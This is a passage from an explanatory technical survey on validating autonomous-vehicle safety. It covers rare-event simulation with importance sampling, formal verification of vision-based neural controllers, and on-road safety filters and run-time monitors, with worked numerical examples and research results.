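*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. The surrounding vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at certain moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a close cut-in. The estimate then weights each crash to correct for the raised probability of these manoeuvres.

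Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost all of the training data comes from moments when no crash is possible. Feng and colleagues' *dense* reinforcement learning removes those moments and joins up the rest. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not improve.

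The basic estimation experiment tested a simulated car over 400 metres of two-lane highway. The car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and 3.21 times per 1,000 tests, before weighting, in the trained traffic. To get a confidence interval of 30% either side of the estimate, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but an average of only 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. They report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments, which included tests of a real car on two tracks. That car ran open-source driving software and reacted to virtual traffic.

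The 91,000 tests don't include those used to train the traffic, although the same traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, with a similar speed-up. Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that its expected result is the same as that of their simulated ordinary traffic, so any error in how that traffic represents real drivers remains. The method could also miss some crashes. If a crash starts from a moment that the method wrongly classifies as safe, the traffic behaves normally at that moment, so the crash would probably be too rare to appear in 91,000 tests.

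When Feng and colleagues let the network learn from traffic that it was itself controlling, the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed set of behaviours.

### Proposals that depend on the state

The 2024 study by Delecki and colleagues also adapts the disturbances to the situation. A small neural network takes the current state and gives the centre and spread of a bell curve, from which the algorithm draws the next disturbance. Since only the disturbances have a changed distribution, everything else cancels from the weight:

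w(τ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

To train the network, the algorithm keeps a set of runs and repeatedly draws a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. It accepts the replacement with probability min(1, w′/w), where w and w′ are the weights of the old and new runs, each multiplied by a factor that is close to one for failures and falls smoothly towards zero for safe runs. It then refits the network to the updated set. The final estimate uses every simulated run, so the total number of simulations includes the training runs.

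The table gives the average error with 50,000 runs:

| Method | Pendulum | Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The failure probabilities ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000. A crosswalk run has 100 time steps with five disturbances each, so the method handled 500 disturbances per run. On the pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found both kinds of fall. The 6% error on the pendulum is about as small as the experiment could measure, because the reference value came from roughly 200 failures and is uncertain by about 7%.

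A single bell curve could still miss failures if two very different disturbances were dangerous in the same state. Delecki and colleagues suggest more flexible proposal distributions as the next step.

### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

The usual confidence interval for importance sampling relies on having enough runs for the average to settle down, and the truck example shows how misleading it can be. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound that is valid for any fixed number of runs. They draw a fraction α of the runs from a distribution s that targets failures and the rest from the nominal distribution p. This *defensive mixture* keeps every weight below 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

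P_fail ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of its terms.

The bound holds even if s misses a whole group of failures, but a tight bound takes many runs, because it has to allow for failures that s never produces and that only the runs drawn from p could reveal. In the truck example with failures on both sides, the last term is about 17/N for an even mixture and 95% confidence. With 450 runs, the bound is therefore about 4%, which is correct but about 600 times the true probability. Reducing the last term to 1 in 100,000 would take 1.7 million runs.

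Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on much more common failures. In one experiment, they worked out which starting positions and speeds were safe for a car that could brake at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated a car that braked at only 3, and about 0.85% of the supposedly safe starts ended in a collision. As they added runs, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for direct simulation. This advantage can't last indefinitely, because the mixture always includes some safe runs, which keep V above zero.

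For a simulated quadrotor with a true failure probability of about 1.37%, the method gave an upper bound of 1.38% after a million runs, compared with 1.43% for direct simulation. The improvement is small, and neither experiment shows that the method can certify failure probabilities near one in a million.

### From one scenario to a rate per mile

A failure probability per cut-in becomes a crash rate only when engineers know how often cut-ins happen. If scenario i occurs eᵢ times per mile and ends in a collision with probability Pᵢ, the overall rate is

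R = e₁P₁ + e₂P₂ + … + eₙPₙ.

The frequencies eᵢ are known as *exposure*. Here is an invented example for the truck:

| Scenario | Encounters per 100,000 miles | Collision probability | Collisions per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 2,000 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 |
| Hard braking ahead | 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |
| Car ahead swerves to reveal a stopped vehicle | 1 | 10⁻³ | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

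The third scenario is 2,000 times rarer than the first but contributes almost as much risk. Its frequency is also the hardest to measure. If engineers saw it four times in 400,000 recorded miles, the 95% interval for its frequency is about 0.3 to 2.6 per 100,000 miles. Even with a perfect simulator, it could contribute from 0.3 to 2.6 collisions per 100 million miles.

Together, the scenarios must cover everything the truck might encounter, and they must not overlap, or engineers will count some collisions twice. Exposure depends partly on how the truck drives. If it leaves larger gaps than human drivers do, more cars will probably cut in, so frequencies taken from human driving may be too low. To compare the result with injury rates, engineers have to multiply each term by the chance that such a collision injures someone.

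The 400-metre tests by Feng and colleagues are easier to convert to a crash rate per mile because they sample stretches of road instead of particular scenarios. Dividing the crash probability per test, 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, by a quarter of a mile gives about 0.6 crashes per million miles. This rate applies only to that driving model on that simulated two-lane highway, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's record on city streets.

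Popov and colleagues include exposure in their eight-state model of driving, in which the car sometimes has to brake for a hazard. If perception misses one hazard in 1,000 and the driving software is otherwise perfect, the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours. Dividing that probability by the hours and then by the average speed gives a rate per mile.

That result depends heavily on how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident. Even if the car met only ten hazards an hour, it would overlook about 91 over the whole period, so the model implies that fewer than 1 in 90,000 of these ends in a serious accident. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some parameters like this may be impossible to measure accurately. They suggest trying a range of values to see how large a parameter can be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

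### What the confidence interval leaves out

The confidence interval around an importance sampling estimate covers only chance variation between runs, assuming the proposal distribution reaches all the important failures. It doesn't cover errors in exposure, the simulator or the nominal distribution, and even a small error in the assumed spread of sensor errors can shift the estimate far more than chance does.

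Importance sampling makes errors in the nominal distribution easier to study. Engineers can replace p in the weights with a different nominal distribution and recalculate the estimate from the same runs. They can then report the range of failure probabilities across all the values of the standard deviation that fit their data. This works only if the original runs cover the failures that matter under the new distribution. Reweighting can't correct a simulator in which the truck brakes better than it does in reality.

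A new software release can change which runs fail, so the old results may no longer apply. In his thesis, Corso proposes reusing estimates of how dangerous each state is, learned from searches of earlier versions. This can reduce the number of new simulations needed, but engineers still have to run the new software to find out where it fails.

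## What can formal methods prove about a vehicle?

Estimates from simulation can miss failures that didn't occur in any run. A proof covers every trajectory the model allows, not just a sample. But it covers only the model, so the vehicle could still fail because of something the engineers left out.

Suppose a car is braking for a stationary obstacle. The gap is between 29 and 31 metres, the speed is between 14.5 and 15.5 metres per second, and the brakes slow the car by 5 to 6 metres per second every second. Testing ten values of each would take 1,000 runs and still leave infinitely many combinations untested. A proof needs only one calculation. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so it is longest at the highest speed with the weakest braking:

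15.5² / (2 × 5) = 24.0 metres.

The gap is at least 29 metres, so the car always stops about 5 metres short or better.

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels up to 7.75 metres before it starts to slow, and the longest stopping distance rises to 31.8 metres. The proof then fails because the car can crash. For example, a car that starts 29 metres from the obstacle at 15.5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared hits it at about 5.3 metres per second. If engineers left the delay out of the model, their safety proof would be valid for the model, but the real car could still crash.

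### Following a set of states

Few systems have a formula as simple as the one for stopping distance. Engineers usually have to follow the whole set of possible states forward in time. *Forward reachability* starts with the set R₀ of possible starting states and computes

R₍ₜ₊₁₎ = { f(s, x) : s ∈ Rₜ, x ∈ X },

where f gives the next state and X is the set of allowed disturbances. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed. If a step adds no states that were not in the earlier sets, the system is safe at all later times too. *Backward reachability* starts from the collisions instead and finds every state that could lead to one, as do the Hamilton–Jacobi methods behind some safety filters.

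The calculation is easiest for a *linear* system, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old values and the disturbances. For the braking car without a delay, the gap after one second is (old gap) − v + b/2, and the speed is v − b. The gap is then between 16 and 19.5 metres, and the speed between 8.5 and 10.5 metres per second.

These two ranges form a rectangle, but the car can't reach about 36% of it. For example, the gap can be 16 metres only if the car started at the highest speed and braked least, so its speed must be 10.5. A *zonotope* can exclude these unreachable states. It is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Here the centre is a gap of 17.75 metres and a speed of 9.5, and the vectors are (1, 0) for the starting gap, (−0.5, 0.5) for the starting speed and (0.25, −0.5) for the braking. To compute the next step, a program applies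 the weights to the centre and each vector, then adds vectors for the new disturbances. CORA, a verification toolbox from TU Munich, supports zonotopes, intervals, polytopes and other shapes.

For a nonlinear system, engineers can use a linear approximation and enlarge the result to cover the error. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second with a heading error of θ drifts sideways by 5 sin θ metres in a second. Replacing sin θ with θ changes this by less than 5 millimetres for angles up to 10 degrees, but by about 12 centimetres at 30 degrees. Splitting a large set into smaller ones reduces the error but requires more calculations.

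### False alarms

An *over-approximation* deliberately includes the whole true reachable set and some extra states. If it contains no collisions, neither does the true reachable set, so the proof is valid. But a collision in the over-approximation may be among the extra states, and therefore impossible.

The braking car shows how this happens. A crude way to bound its stopping distance is to divide the stop into time steps and assume that the car holds the highest speed it could have at the start of each step. This never underestimates the distance:

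| Method | Longest stopping distance | Result for a 29-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| One step for the whole stop | 48 m | False alarm |
| Steps of 1 second | 31.6 m | False alarm |
| Steps of 0.5 seconds | 27.8 m | Proof |
| Exact formula | 24.0 m | Proof |

The first two bounds suggest a collision that no car in the model could have. Shorter steps remove the false alarm but need more computation.

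False alarms also arise when a method doesn't track how two quantities are related. For example, a controller might brake at 3 metres per second squared when the gap is 30 metres and at 6 when it is 20. A method that bounds the gap and the braking separately has to allow for braking at 3 when the gap is 20 metres, which never happens with this controller.

### Satisfiability and model checking

Another approach is to describe a failure as a list of constraints and ask a solver whether any values satisfy them all. In the original truck example, the gaps at the three readings are 20, 14 and 8 metres, and the truck fails to brake if a reading exceeds 25. If no error is larger than 17 metres, a collision requires

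20 + e₁ > 25, 14 + e₂ > 25, 8 + e₃ > 25, and every eᵢ ≤ 17.

The third constraint requires an error above 17, which the last one rules out. The list is therefore *unsatisfiable*, so no collision is possible. If the limit were 18 metres, the solver might return errors of 6, 12 and 17.5, which engineers could replay in the simulator.

*Model checking* explores every state of a discrete model to see whether a temporal-logic formula always holds. It suits decision logic well. In a small model of the school-bus problem, the car stops, queries a remote assistant about whether the bus has active signals, and waits or drives on depending on the answer. The checker quickly finds the sequence behind the January incident in Austin if the model allows wrong answers, but it verifies that the car obeys the rule if the model assumes that assistants are always right.

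*Probabilistic model checking* attaches a probability to each transition and calculates the chance V(s) of eventually failing from each state s:

V(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · V(s′),

with V equal to one for a collision and zero for states from which none is possible. For the truck, V is 0.00034 after two missed readings, 4.7 in a million after one, and 7 in 10 million at the start. There is no sampling error, however rare the failure. If engineers don't know how likely another driver is to yield, they can have the checker use whichever choice is worse, which gives an upper bound.

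The number of states limits both kinds of model checking. Ten quantities with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Rounding a continuous quantity such as speed to ten values also changes the system, so the result applies to the real system only if engineers account for the rounding.

### Neural networks

Most networks in verification research use *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a tiny network converts a danger signal x, between 0 and 2, into a braking command:

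y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The command y rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Its first term ranges from 0 to 2 and its second from 0 to 1, so a method that bounds the terms separately can prove only that y lies between −1 and 2. If a negative command means accelerating, the method would falsely warn that the vehicle might accelerate.

*Linear bound propagation* expresses the bounds in terms of x. For x between 0 and 2, the second term is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. The command is therefore at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. In larger networks these bounds are rarely exact, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, for instance by treating the inputs that switch a unit on separately from those that switch it off. If n units could be either on or off, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases.

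Reluplex, a satisfiability-based solver that Guy Katz, Kochenderfer and others published in 2017, was an early landmark. The standard test problems from that period concern 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, for ACAS Xu, a version of the aircraft collision avoidance system. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

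The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The networks in the problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

These sizes are a poor guide to what a proof covers. The competition's traffic-sign problems involve three networks and only three photographs for each. The task is to determine whether small changes to the pixels can alter the network's classification, so a proof doesn't apply to any other photograph, such as one with a branch in front of the sign. Even such local questions can be hard. When the competition's organisers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about small images, 5% remained undecided overall, and 14%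 for one of the six networks.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to make solvers produce proofs of their "safe" verdicts that another program could check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the software as it runs.

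### A generative model in place of the camera

Perception is the hardest part to verify. An engineer can specify a range of gaps, such as 29 to 31 metres, but not every image a camera could record at those distances. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. The system shrinks each picture from a wing-mounted camera to 8 by 16 pixels. A neural network uses this image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

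The Stanford researchers trained a second network, a *generator*, to produce the image. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. The generator and controller together form a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command, and an input that small is one a verifier can handle.

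They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose for any generated image. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. They worked backwards from the runway's edges to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any position across it, provided its heading error was reasonably small. The unproved cells were those near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably doesn't have room to turn. In a second calculation, the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the reachable set had shrunk to a region near the centre, where it stayed.

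The proof also relies on the assumption that the generator can produce every image that matters. To check this, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The matches were generally close but not exact, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. It also leaves out images generated from extreme values of the two extra numbers, because those images were unrealistic. The training images all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway, so the check can't show how the controller would behave in other weather or at other times of day.

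The proof doesn't cover pixel noise either. In earlier work, researchers used adaptive stress testing to find noise sequences that steered an aircraft off the runway. These failures don't contradict the proof, because the generator doesn't produce that noise. In *Verification and Validation of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 talk that used the taxiing system as its example, Corso and Katz argued that regulation should require a wide variety of techniques before certification.

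### Emergency braking from camera images

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the over-approximation in the taxiing study by tracking how steering depends on position and analysing two control steps at once. The computed region where the aircraft could end up shrank from 661 cells to 240, so at least 421 of the original cells were included only because of over-approximation.

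They then applied the method to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using a generator in place of its camera. They divided gaps of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Analysing one step at a time, they couldn't prove that any cell was safe, even when the car was nearly 60 metres away and barely moving. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in each 0.05-second step. But the method rounds its position outwards to whole cells, which are 60 centimetres wide, so in the analysis the car can creep all the way to the obstacle. When they analysed two steps before rounding, they could prove that this car was safe.

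With three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 cells safe and found collisions in 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided. Running the controller at 10 times a second instead of 20 cut the undecided share from 39% to about 7%, because the method rounded less often. The slower controller was easier to verify but slightly less safe, with 1.7% more unsafe cells in simulation.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell of the original problem, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions in 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor and showed that all but one of the 3,868 previously undecided cells were safe. More than half of the proofs combined forward analysis with backward analysis from the collisions.

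They also studied a version with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, for which they trained a generator with extra inputs representing physical conditions such as lighting. These inputs let engineers tell which conditions a proof covers. After 550 hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498, but nearly all the remaining cells had not yet been analysed. They had also replaced the car's original perception network with a simpler one that was easier to verify. It misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for a network of the original size and type.

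This proof is one of the few for a car that cover the whole loop from image to braking to motion. The model has one stationary obstacle, known braking dynamics and error-free speed measurements. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that their image generator matches the camera it replaces, and the images came from a driving simulator.

### Steering from camera images

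Some driving systems use a single *end-to-end* network to turn camera images into driving decisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes their formal verification as much less developed than benchmark testing. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) analysed four steering networks of this kind, which they kept small because verification takes more computation as a network grows. The largest has 101,888 ReLU units and steers a simulated car along a main road with bends.

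They recorded pairs of images from the same points on the road, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. Blending each pair gives a range of images from clear to full strength. At 133 points along the road, they calculated how far any blend could shift the steering from its clear-weather value. The network passed if the average shift stayed within a limit. They also drove the car in each condition, where it had to stay within 0.67 metres of the lane's centre:

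| Condition | Largest distance from the lane's centre | Passed verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The car drove best at night, which failed verification, and worst in low sun, which passed. Ghalan and colleagues found specific fog and night blends that exceeded the limit, so loose bounds don't explain those failures. But the blends vary from point to point in the most harmful way, while a simulated drive has the same fog or darkness throughout.

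The low-sun result also does not prove that the car stays in its lane. The calculation bounds the change in steering, and the researchers converted this into a sideways distance by assuming that an error lasts 1.85 seconds, which they had fitted to simulated drives on another road. This conversion can be unreliable. With a second network, trained only in clear weather, the average steering shift in full-strength low sun was only 37% of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. That network failed verification, but only because of a larger shift at 60% strength, a strength at which the researchers never drove the car.

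The network controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 mph. Ghalan and colleagues excluded intersections from their measurements and left out rain because the simulator draws it with random variation that a blend of two images can't represent. All the images came from the simulator, and a blend of clear and foggy pixels may not look like real light fog.

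## How do safety filters and run-time monitors protect a vehicle on the road?

A *safety filter* checks each action the vehicle plans on the road and changes any that could lead to an unsafe state. It only has to check the next action in the current situation, whereas a proof made before release has to cover every situation the vehicle might meet. A *run-time monitor* checks whether the assumptions behind the driving software and the filter still hold.

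### Control barrier functions

Many filters start from a *safe set*, the states in which the vehicle should stay. Engineers describe it with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For car following, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use

h = D − 1.8v,

where D is the gap in metres and v is the following car's speed in metres per second. The headway of 1.8 seconds comes from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h.

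The filter allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant that engineers choose. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Even if the car always uses the full allowance, h falls as e^(−γt) and never reaches zero. If some available action satisfies the condition in every state, h is a *control barrier function*, and a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

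Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car doing a steady 20, and γ is 0.5 per second. The margin is 50 − 45 = 5 metres. The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, so if the following car accelerates at a, the margin changes at a rate of −5 − 1.8a. The condition is

−5 − 1.8a ≥ −2.5, so a ≤ −1.4.

The car therefore has to brake at 1.4 metres per second squared or more, and the filter makes the smallest correction needed. If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1.4. If the planner is already braking at 2, the filter changes nothing. A smaller γ makes the filter act earlier. With γ at 0.2, it would require braking of 2.2 here, and with γ at 1, it would not require any braking yet.

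The filter's protection depends on the accuracy of its measurements. If perception overstates the gap by 5 metres, the margin appears to be 10 metres, the condition becomes −5 − 1.8a ≥ −5, and the filter requires no braking. Without braking, the true margin of 5 metres would be gone in one second. The filter begins to brake as the measured gap shrinks, and if the error stays at 5 metres, the car ends up at least 31 metres behind the lead car instead of 36. That is tolerable, but if perception misses the lead car completely, the filter does not brake for it.

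### When the brakes can't do what the filter asks

*Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) stresses that the guarantee depends on h being a valid control barrier function. The simple headway function is valid only if the brakes have no limit. Suppose a stationary car comes into view 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 metres per second. The margin is still 5 metres, so the state counts as safe, but the filter requires braking of 12.5 metres per second squared, which is more than tyres can manage on a dry road. If the moving car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 62.5 metres to stop and will crash. Ames and colleagues therefore derive other functions that account for the braking limit, so that the car can still keep its headway from every state in the safe set.

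A cut-in can also put a vehicle outside the safe set without warning, and no filter can guarantee safety from a state that is already too dangerous. When the car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the truck from the first section, the truck's margin is −25 metres, and the filter requires braking of about 10 metres per second squared.

A safety filter can also fail because the vehicle's brakes respond late. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested a filter on a real heavy truck without a trailer. The truck followed a recorded car that braked hard from 16 metres per second. The filter kept the truck at a safe distance in simulation, but repeatedly failed to on the road because of the brake delay. The truck's actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 metres per second squared.

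Researchers added a term that makes the truck brake harder, especially when the margin is small, and tested nine settings with three runs each. Five settings kept the safe distance. One of these made the truck follow about 25 metres further back than before, while another added less than 5 metres. The theory guaranteed much less than the tests achieved. For the setting that added less than 5 metres, it guaranteed only that the truck would get no more than 4.4 metres closer than the safe distance, so the only evidence that the truck keeps the full distance is three runs of one braking event.

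A filter can still correct a very poor planner. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged between 7 and 29 collisions with the road boundary in each of four simulated scenarios, and none with the filter. But the planner's mistakes are easier to correct than late brakes or wrong measurements, which affect the filter too.

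### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Finding a valid control barrier function takes skill, but *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes one from a model of the vehicle. It gives each state s a value V(s), the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the vehicle responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances in the model. For a car braking towards a stationary obstacle, V is the gap left after the car stops with the weakest brakes the model allows. If V(s) is negative, the worst disturbances can force a failure from s.

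The calculation works backwards from the end of a fixed period:

V(s, t) = min{ margin at s, max over actions of min over disturbances of V(s′, t + 1) },

where s′ is the next state. The exact method stores V on a grid, which would need 10¹⁶ points for a model with eight quantities and 100 values of each. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V for larger models, and in doing so they lose the guarantee.

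Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested such a network on a full-size electric car. Their model has eight quantities, including speed, sideslip and steering angle. The network also takes the shape of the road ahead and the assumed grip of the tyres as inputs, so engineers don't have to retrain it for each road. At each step, the filter uses a graphics card in the car to compare 129 possible commands. Of those that keep V high enough, it picks the one closest to the driver's. If none of them do, a learned recovery policy takes over.

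A professional driver on a closed, dry test area then tried to leave a marked corridor, driving at up to 20.8 metres per second and close to the limit of grip. The car stayed in the corridor in every session. The filter changed the driver's commands 84.1% of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver. Because the driver was trying to leave the corridor, that percentage is a poor guide to how often the filter would interfere with ordinary driving.

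"In the corridor" refers only to the car's centre of gravity, so part of the bodywork could have been outside. The tests used only two courses and no other traffic. Sahin and colleagues also say their network is not formally certified.

In their simulations, the filter's safety depended heavily on the friction coefficient it assumed. With the correct value, the filter never let the car leave the corridor, and errors of up to about 0.1 did no harm. When the true coefficient was 0.72 and the filter assumed 0.92, the car left the corridor in 73% of trials. Assuming too little friction was safer in this case, but the car still left in 17% of trials when the filter assumed 0.52. On the real car, they tested only assumed values within about 0.12 of the true one.

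### Keeping a way out

A *backup controller* is a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as braking to a stop in the lane. Before allowing an action, the filter predicts what would happen if the vehicle took that action and then switched to the backup. If the vehicle would stop safely, the filter allows the action. If not, the filter immediately starts the backup, which the previous check showed to be safe.

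Suppose the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared after half a second, and the lead car might brake at 8. The car, travelling at 25 metres per second, needs 75 metres to stop, and the lead car, travelling at 20, needs 25, so the smallest safe gap is 50 metres. In the earlier example, the backup would have to start at once, whereas the headway filter required only gentle braking. The headway filter would accept a gap of 45 metres, but the car would then hit the lead car if the lead car braked at 8 metres per second squared. However, the backup brakes fully even though the lead car will probably keep driving.

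A fixed backup also wastes options, because a car that can't stop in time may be able to change lanes. *Online verification* solves this by computing a new backup for each plan. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe these steps:

1. The planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
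2. The verifier computes everywhere that each of them could legally go.
3. It finds the last moment on the path at which the car could still avoid all those places.
4. From that moment, it plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area.
5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car follows the new path. Otherwise it continues on the previous verified path, including its emergency manoeuvre if necessary.

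The third step keeps the method from being too cautious to be practical, because the verifier only has to approve the plan's first moments and an escape manoeuvre. If another car is travelling at 15 metres per second and might brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3, its possible positions span 5.5 metres after one second and 44 metres after three. Few plans would stay clear of such large areas to the end.

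In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. They tested the method in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, and the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looks three to six seconds ahead and models other road users as simpler and more mobile than they are, which makes the calculation fast without leaving out any real movement.

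Legal safety does not cover a driver who runs a red light, although Pek and Althoff say that their predictions adjust to individual road users who misbehave. They assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If the car misses a pedestrian, the verifier has no predicted positions for that person and may approve a path that hits them.

| Method | Guarantee if its model and measurements are right | Computing while driving |
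|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The vehicle stays in the safe set, provided an allowed action always exists | Very little: one small optimisation per step |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The vehicle avoids failure from every state where that is possible against the worst modelled disturbance | Little with a grid, more with a network; most of the work comes before release |
| Backup controller | A verified manoeuvre is always available | One prediction of the manoeuvre per step |
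| Online verification | The vehicle causes no collision while others obey the rules | The most: predictions for every nearby road user and a new manoeuvre for each plan |

The computation time needed for online verification varies with the traffic. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore propose starting with a coarse, cautious check and refining it if there is time. In heavy traffic, the car may have to act on the coarse result and brake when a finer check would have let it continue.

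Engineers can also combine filters, as *Layered Safety* (2026) did on a four-legged robot avoiding rolling balls. A filter that plans ahead ran first, followed by a fast one that reacts to the present moment. The combination had the highest success rate in every experiment. When used alone, the fast filter failed partly because it did not look far enough ahead and partly because its model ignored the robot's physical limits, a weakness it shares with the simple headway function.

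### Monitoring the assumptions

These filters all rely on assumptions about the road, the sensors or other drivers. When a monitor detects signs that an assumption no longer holds, it slows the vehicle, widens its safety margins or stops it.

The simplest monitors check whether the vehicle is still within its operational design domain (ODD). They have to react early, because a comfortable stop from 25 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres. If the monitor detects fog only once the car is in it, the car drives outside its ODD for that whole distance. Some limits are hard to measure. To protect the filter that Sahin and colleagues tested, a monitor would need to detect a drop in grip of little more than 0.1, preferably before the car reaches the slippery patch.

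A second type of monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs. A perception network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from those of the training images. Another option is to train several networks separately and raise an alarm when they disagree. The alarm threshold is hard to set because a car checks its inputs so often. At ten independent checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. The monitor may also flag a strange but harmless image and miss a familiar one that leads to a serious mistake. School buses were familiar to Waymo's cars, so a monitor for unfamiliar images would probably not have caught the school-bus fault. A monitor that checked each plan against the written rule might have caught it, provided it recognised the bus correctly.

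A monitor can also compare predictions with later measurements. In the truck's most likely failure, the measured gap stays at about 25 metres for three readings. If a radar shows that the gap is closing at 6 metres per second, the third reading should be 12 metres lower than the first. But the sensor errors have a standard deviation of 5 metres, so the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 7 metres from noise alone. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the third reading was at least 12 metres higher than predicted would therefore raise false alarms in about 4% of normal comparisons.

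### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past prediction errors into a safety margin without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Engineers collect n cases and record how wrong the prediction was in each. To cover a new case with probability 1 − α, they sort the errors and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin q. Then

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

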